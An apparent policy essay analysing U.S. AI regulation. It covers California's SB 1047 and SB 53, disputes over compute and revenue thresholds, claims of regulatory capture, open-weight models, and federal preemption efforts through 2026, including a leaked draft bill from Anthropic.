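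Training cost is also hard to assign when one developer builds on another's work. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) give the example of a model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama models on reasoning examples. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, but that the total would be closer to $1 billion if it included all the related research at both companies.

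These objections fit the California bills only in part. SB 1047 counted the market price of the computing used in training and left out salaries and general research. It also covered a model only if training exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million, so as computing got cheaper, a run of 10^26 operations would eventually have cost less than $100 million and no longer been covered. The example of the well-funded team of PhD students is a better objection, as is that of a startup that spends more than $10 million fine-tuning a foreign open model without knowing how much the original cost to train.

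The "time bomb" is a bigger problem for SB 53, which has no price test. As chips improve, small companies will cross its threshold of 10^26 operations, although they will face only the lighter duties. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", which suggests that a startup that fine-tunes somebody else's model doesn't have to count the computing power used to train it.

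In their May 2025 article, Perault and Appenzeller recommended revenue as a better threshold, because a company with enough sales can afford lawyers. SB 53 then used revenue to decide which companies have the heavier duties. In the later conversation, they objected that one company, which had reached $500 million in annualized revenue after about 15 months with few employees, would have the same obligations as Google.

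The dispute at this point is about how high to set the threshold. Their article cites a Texas proposal with a $100 billion threshold, which would probably separate Little Tech from larger companies. In 2025 that threshold would have exempted both OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes little sense in a law about frontier models. A young lab may spend all its revenue on chips and have no profit. Perault also agreed on a Lawfare podcast that a threshold can discourage a startup from growing, but a company seems unlikely to turn away customers to avoid a cost like the 0.4% in the example.

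The firm's alternative, regulating only the misuse of AI, works well for fraud or discrimination, where there is somebody to sue. It works less well when a model evades its developer's control, a danger explicitly included in SB 53, because there may be no person who misused the model to punish.

### Which labs fought the bills

Most of the largest companies didn't want SB 1047, which weakens the claim that it favored them. Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers lengthy letters, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), and OpenAI opposed the bill too. Opponents warned about the cost to startups, though the large companies among them compete with startups. Anthropic won several amendments and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building frontier models, backed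 the bill.

In a 2024 op-ed in The Wall Street Journal, Andreessen Horowitz accused the big companies of wanting regulation and claimed that the "true purpose" of AI safety rules was to suppress open models and deter startups. It quoted Microsoft's president and OpenAI's chief executive calling for stronger controls. Both companies then opposed SB 1047, the first serious attempt to impose such controls. They may have wanted rules in general but disliked these ones, or expected more influence over a federal law, but their conduct doesn't suggest that they saw the bill as protection from competitors. Newsom also gave startups little support in his veto message, where he complained that the bill ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

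The fight over SB 53 was similar but quieter. Albergotti (2025) reports in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that OpenAI warned lawmakers against creating the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to the environmental review law that many Californians blame for the state's housing shortage. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the industry's largest names spent millions on a late campaign against the bill. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and advocacy groups sponsored it.

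Anthropic's support for SB 53 is the best evidence for the entrenchment argument. Much of the law requires what the major labs already said they did, so it probably requires little change from Anthropic, while a less careful competitor would have to catch up. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented this as a "level playing field". But the heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so those competitors are mostly OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argues that the law's narrow scope is its strength, provided that the state keeps its definition of the frontier up to date.

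The industry's influence is easier to see in what lawmakers took out of the bill. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists changes that lawmakers made "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, which were due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The first two changes helped the largest labs, and the third helped growing companies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state now has no systematic way to check whether labs keep their promises and has to rely on whistleblowers, the press and the attorney general's suspicions. Regulatory capture can produce a weak law as well as a burdensome one, and the public record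 of SB 53 fits a weak law better. To prove that capture weakened the bill, critics would have to show that audits would have been worth their cost.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and there is still little evidence of what it costs. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) write that courts reviewing state laws rarely see systematic data on the laws' costs or benefits. They propose that companies report their compliance costs anonymously but give no estimate for SB 53. The first official reports under the law are due in January 2027, but they will cover safety incidents and whistleblower complaints, so they won't show whether the law has hurt startups.

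### Startups and open models

Swarztrauber discussed the startups' side in a January 2025 episode with Garry Tan, chief executive of Y Combinator, a startup accelerator that takes stakes in the companies it trains. According to the episode description, Little Tech wants "open standards, fair competition rules" and protection from both regulatory costs and Big Tech copycats. These requests go beyond opposing safety bills and are compatible with antitrust enforcement.

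Three days earlier he had discussed DeepSeek with Hammond and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a science and technology think tank. DeepSeek had released a reasoning model, R1, and according to the description claimed to have made it for $6 million, while OpenAI had spent hundreds of millions on its nearest equivalent. The description advises skepticism, and the figure leaves out most of the research behind the model. But a $6 million model would have been far below SB 1047's threshold. That is reassuring for startups, which could compete without coming under the law, but it is a problem for the bill's supporters because a dangerous model might escape the law too.

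In August 2025 another guest, Charles Clancy of the research organization MITRE, cited a finding that Chinese open models beat American ones on key benchmarks. In late 2026 the best open models are still Chinese, though they trail the best closed ones by some months. Appenzeller partly blames the Chinese lead in open models on American companies' fear of liability. He names no company that withheld a model for this reason, and neither California bill was in force when he said it. A lab that has spent billions on training also has a simpler reason to keep its weights private: it wants customers to pay.

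The safety case against unrestricted release is that nobody can undo it. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a user and repair a faulty safeguard. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy them and train the safeguards away. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has said that developers who release an open model have "no real recourse to pull it back". Andreessen Horowitz replied in its op-ed that studies from Stanford and RAND found no greater risk from open models than from closed ones. Appenzeller adds that criminals can download a foreign model.

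Those studies covered models from 2024 or earlier, which could do much less than today's. The point about foreign models is persuasive when an equally capable one is already public, and SB 1047 made a similar allowance by excluding harms from information people could reasonably find elsewhere. The point is less persuasive for a model well ahead of anything already published. If Chinese developers need only some months to catch up, withholding American weights delays access to that level of capability by only those months, but this could be enough time to fix software flaws a new model can find.

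## The fight over blocking state AI laws

Like California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models (the RAISE Act and SB 315). Other state laws deal with deepfakes, chatbots and the software that helps decide who gets housing or a loan. Congress can override such laws, and since 2025 Republican leaders have repeatedly tried to. Both sides say they are protecting people from the power of the largest companies.

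### The ten-year moratorium

The first attempt was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's 2025 tax and spending package. According to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, the House version barred states, cities and counties from enforcing any law that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The ban would have lasted ten years.

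Republicans chose a budget bill because it could pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. But under the Senate's Byrd Rule, everything in such a bill must directly concern the budget. The House had attached the ban to $500 million for modernizing government systems with AI, but Americans for Tax Reform, a free-market group, thought this link probably wouldn't satisfy the rule. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made compliance with the ban a condition of money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a program in Swarztrauber's own field that pays states to extend high-speed internet.

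Cruz then softened the condition. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a summary of the revised plan, describes a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, run through BEAD. States that took the money would have to pause enforcement of certain AI laws for ten years, and other states would not. The Center for American Progress' *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* disputes this, arguing that the wording put the program's entire $42.45 billion at risk. The committee's Democrats read the wording the same way. The Senate parliamentarian, who applies the Byrd Rule, reportedly also had doubts about the revised text but eventually cleared it.

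The new fund averaged less than $10 million a state after a deduction for negotiating bulk contracts, while BEAD as a whole averaged about $850 million. If only the new fund was at stake, as Cruz maintained, California could easily have refused the money and kept its laws, and companies would still have faced a patchwork. His critics read the bill as putting all BEAD money at stake, which would have made the pause hard for most states to refuse and therefore hardly voluntary. The Daily Signal objected from the right that even the larger sum might not persuade California and New York, while small conservative states and rural communities would be "hostage".

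Cruz's main argument was about China. He said the United States had to choose between entrepreneurial freedom and Europe's "command-and-control policies", and that no single state should set AI rules for the whole country. In the last days of the fight, he made a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. The deal cut the pause to five years and exempted state laws on child safety and on performers' control over their own likeness. Blackburn then abandoned it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

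The vote makes the defeat look more one-sided than it was. Nearly all of the moratorium's supporters must have voted to remove it after the deal collapsed, so the count doesn't show how many senators would have accepted the five-year version.

### Why both sides feared capture

Supporters of the moratorium said that state laws protected incumbents. Cruz's summary quotes Vice President JD Vance warning that restricting AI's development would "unfairly benefit incumbents in the space". The committee collected endorsements in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, including one from the American Innovators Network, which represents startups and called the patchwork of state laws "a complete barrier to entry". The investor Joe Lonsdale made a similar argument in *Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups*.

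This is the fixed-cost argument from the California debate, applied to every state with its own rules. If one state's reporting rules cost a company $100,000 a year, twenty unrelated sets of rules would cost it $2 million a year, whether it is a startup or a big lab.

The endorsements contain no figures of this kind. The best evidence that the patchwork exists comes from opponents of the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general wrote that the moratorium would affect "hundreds of existing and pending state laws". But many pending bills never pass, and some existing laws regulate the government's own technology purchases, which wouldn't burden most startups. Costs also don't rise in proportion to the number of laws when one safety report can meet several states' requirements.

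Opponents feared the moratorium would free Big Tech from rules. In *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*, the Heritage Foundation argued the moratorium would override state efforts to curb Big Tech's "worst abuses" and put no federal safeguards in their place. The American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, said the technology industry was also trying to use trade agreements to block nearly 50 state policies on AI and children's online safety. Both groups' statements appear in *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, which the committee's Democrats published.

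The lobbying gives this side some support. The committee's list of endorsements quotes no individual AI company, but it includes the Consumer Technology Association and the Information Technology Industry Council, trade groups whose members include some of the largest technology companies. If the patchwork mainly protected those companies from startups, their trade groups would probably defend it or keep quiet. This isn't conclusive, because a large company may want to save money even if its smaller rivals save relatively more. But it suggests that large companies saw state laws as a burden rather than as protection from startups.

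Whether preemption helps incumbents depends mostly on what replaces the state laws and who is exempt from the new rules. The moratorium included no replacement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says this confuses the debate, because the usual case for preemption assumes that Congress will set a rule of its own. Startups complain that state laws cover them. Lawmakers can fix that by exempting small companies, as SB 53 mostly does, without exempting Google and OpenAI.

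The opponents had the better argument about capture in 2025, although some of them exaggerated. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, warned that the ban would block suits over fraud or wrongful death whenever AI was involved. The Senate version made an exception for "generally applicable" laws, which should have preserved many such suits. The ban would have freed large companies from most rules aimed specifically at AI, but some other rules would still have applied to them.

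### The split on the right

The moratorium divided conservatives partly along the same lines as antitrust did. The free-market groups Americans for Prosperity, Americans for Tax Reform and the Club for Growth backed Cruz. Senator Josh Hawley, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Heritage opposed him. Seventeen Republican governors objected to "burying" such a sweeping provision in a budget bill, and 260 state lawmakers complained that it would halt laws they had already passed.

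Vance doesn't fit this pattern. He had praised Lina Khan's antitrust work, but Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) reports that he wanted preemption to keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future. A conservative who distrusts both Google and California's legislature has to decide which is the bigger threat. Republicans in state government had another reason to oppose the moratorium, which would have taken away their own powers.

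Some opponents also tried to use Cruz's own record against him. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, planned advertisements reminding conservatives that Cruz and others had warned about superhuman AI "going rogue", according to the Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025).

Heritage disagreed with Cruz mainly about what Congress should do first. In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, it said Congress should pass federal standards before it considers preempting state laws. The Daily Signal's *Tech Neutrality Lets Big Tech Off the Hook* uses the line "If you want seatbelts, you must require seatbelts" to make the same demand.

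Free-market groups were more willing to block the states first and trust Congress to act later. Digital Liberty's *Senator Cruz Leads on AI* cites the ban on taxing internet access, which also began as a temporary moratorium. Congress kept renewing it and made it permanent "once everyone was used to it". Digital Liberty presents this as an encouraging precedent, but the same history shows why Heritage might not trust a "temporary pause". A company that is already exempt from state laws has less reason to help Congress write a federal law.

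### How Swarztrauber covered the fight

Swarztrauber discussed the defeat with two FAI colleagues a few days later. His guests were James Wallner, the foundation's vice president for policy, and Luke Hogg, his co-author on the FCC filing. The show notes on The Dynamist call Cruz's use of broadband money "clever", apparently because it got the moratorium past the Byrd Rule. They describe the vote as "a decisive defeat for the tech industry" and present the fight as a test of whether conservatives would override state authority to help American technology companies compete.

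In November 2025, with a second attempt under way, he interviewed Dean Ball, who had returned to FAI after serving as the main staff drafter of the White House's AI Action Plan. The episode notes describe the new proposal as "an effective ban on state-level AI regulation". They also raise the question of whether Congress could create a standard that "goes beyond simply telling states what they can't do". That question identifies the first moratorium's central weakness, and a committed supporter of Cruz's plan would probably have worded it more gently. But the notes are unsigned, and they give equal space to supporters' promise of federal safeguards on AI safety and child protection.

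Swarztrauber doesn't appear to have stated a position on preemption. The articles listed in his FAI biography cover the FCC, Chinese semiconductors, online age verification and Slater's nomination. His phrase "institutional capture" referred to federal software contracts. People from Heritage and the American Economic Liberties Project, which both opposed the moratorium, signed his antitrust letter, which might suggest that he opposes preemption too. But he also spent years at TechFreedom and in a deregulatory FCC, which might suggest the opposite.

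The notes don't record where his FAI guests stood either. Wallner and Hogg were there to explain a defeat, and Ball to discuss a plan that the White House supported. Ball criticized SB 1047, but disliking one state's bill doesn't mean he wanted Congress to block all state AI laws.

### The defense bill and the executive order

The second attempt, which failed, used the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill that Congress almost always passes. Trump supported the idea, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to add it to the bill. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed it. This time Republicans couldn't pass it in the Senate without Democratic votes. In *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, the Institute for Law & AI calculated that they would need seven and thought the effort was unlikely to succeed.

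Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. A president can't cancel a state law by decree, so the order put pressure on states instead. It created a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and directed the Commerce Department to list laws for the task force to challenge. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, one of several experts quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), expected the order to discourage some Republican state legislators but provoke many Democratic ones.

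The order also shows that the moratorium's opponents had some effect. According to CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, the final text emphasized working with Congress more than a leaked draft had, and included a promise not to seek preemption of state child-safety laws. Blackburn had gotten Cruz to agree to a similar exemption.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt "state AI laws that impose undue burdens" and to set a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The Free State Foundation's *White House to Congress* (2026) welcomed the request as "exactly what the moment calls for". Heritage might not have welcomed it, because a minimal standard could leave the largest labs with fewer duties than they already have in California.

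### Bills that put something in place of state law

The next proposals included federal duties. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, but the two sponsors introduced a version of it in July as the FRONTIER Act. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a separate Senate draft from September that combined preemption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models.

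On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft differs from the moratorium on the two points that matter most for regulatory capture.

| | Moratorium (2025) | House draft (June 2026) | Anthropic's draft (leaked October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws blocked | Most laws aimed at AI | Laws on the development of AI models | Rules on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
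| Federal duties in return | None | Addressing and disclosing catastrophic risks, with audits twice a year | Safety plans, incident reports and an outside evaluation every 180 days |
| Who has the duties | Nobody | Large developers | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, in two tiers, with a revenue test of $500 million |

Rijo (2026) points out in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the draft's computing threshold is a tenth of SB 53's. The bill would therefore reach smaller developers, but they would escape the heavier duties if the revenue test works as it does in California. That would give startups much of what they wanted from preemption, so the stronger worry about regulatory capture is how strictly the draft would treat Anthropic and its large rivals.

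Safety advocates said Anthropic's draft bill would be too lenient. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the draft blocks much the same state laws as the FRONTIER Act but requires no license for the outside evaluators, who could certify themselves. The labs could also pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. That would be a classic case of regulatory capture, because the regulated company would choose and pay a lenient inspector.

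The draft would also make it hard to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Hashim adds that state legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model over catastrophic risk, and that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If the rules proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen them.

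Anthropic had some reason to fear an official who could switch off its products, given its dispute with the Department of War. A court hearing is a reasonable protection against abuse of that power. That fear less clearly justifies unlicensed evaluators or a ban on future standards, and those provisions would help every large lab.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft as a partial translation of the company's proposals. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in return for "a very strong federal standard". Mowshowitz replies that the draft did not set such a standard, and by Cimino's own test he seems to be right. Free-market conservatives had the opposite complaint about Anthropic. Jon Decker of American Commitment,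 writing in the Washington Examiner, told the company to drop its "regulate-us-please" advocacy and compete.

Cimino called the preemption language "not precise enough" and has promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). He wants to make clear that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. The labs would then face some differences between state rules, but a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford to deal with them.
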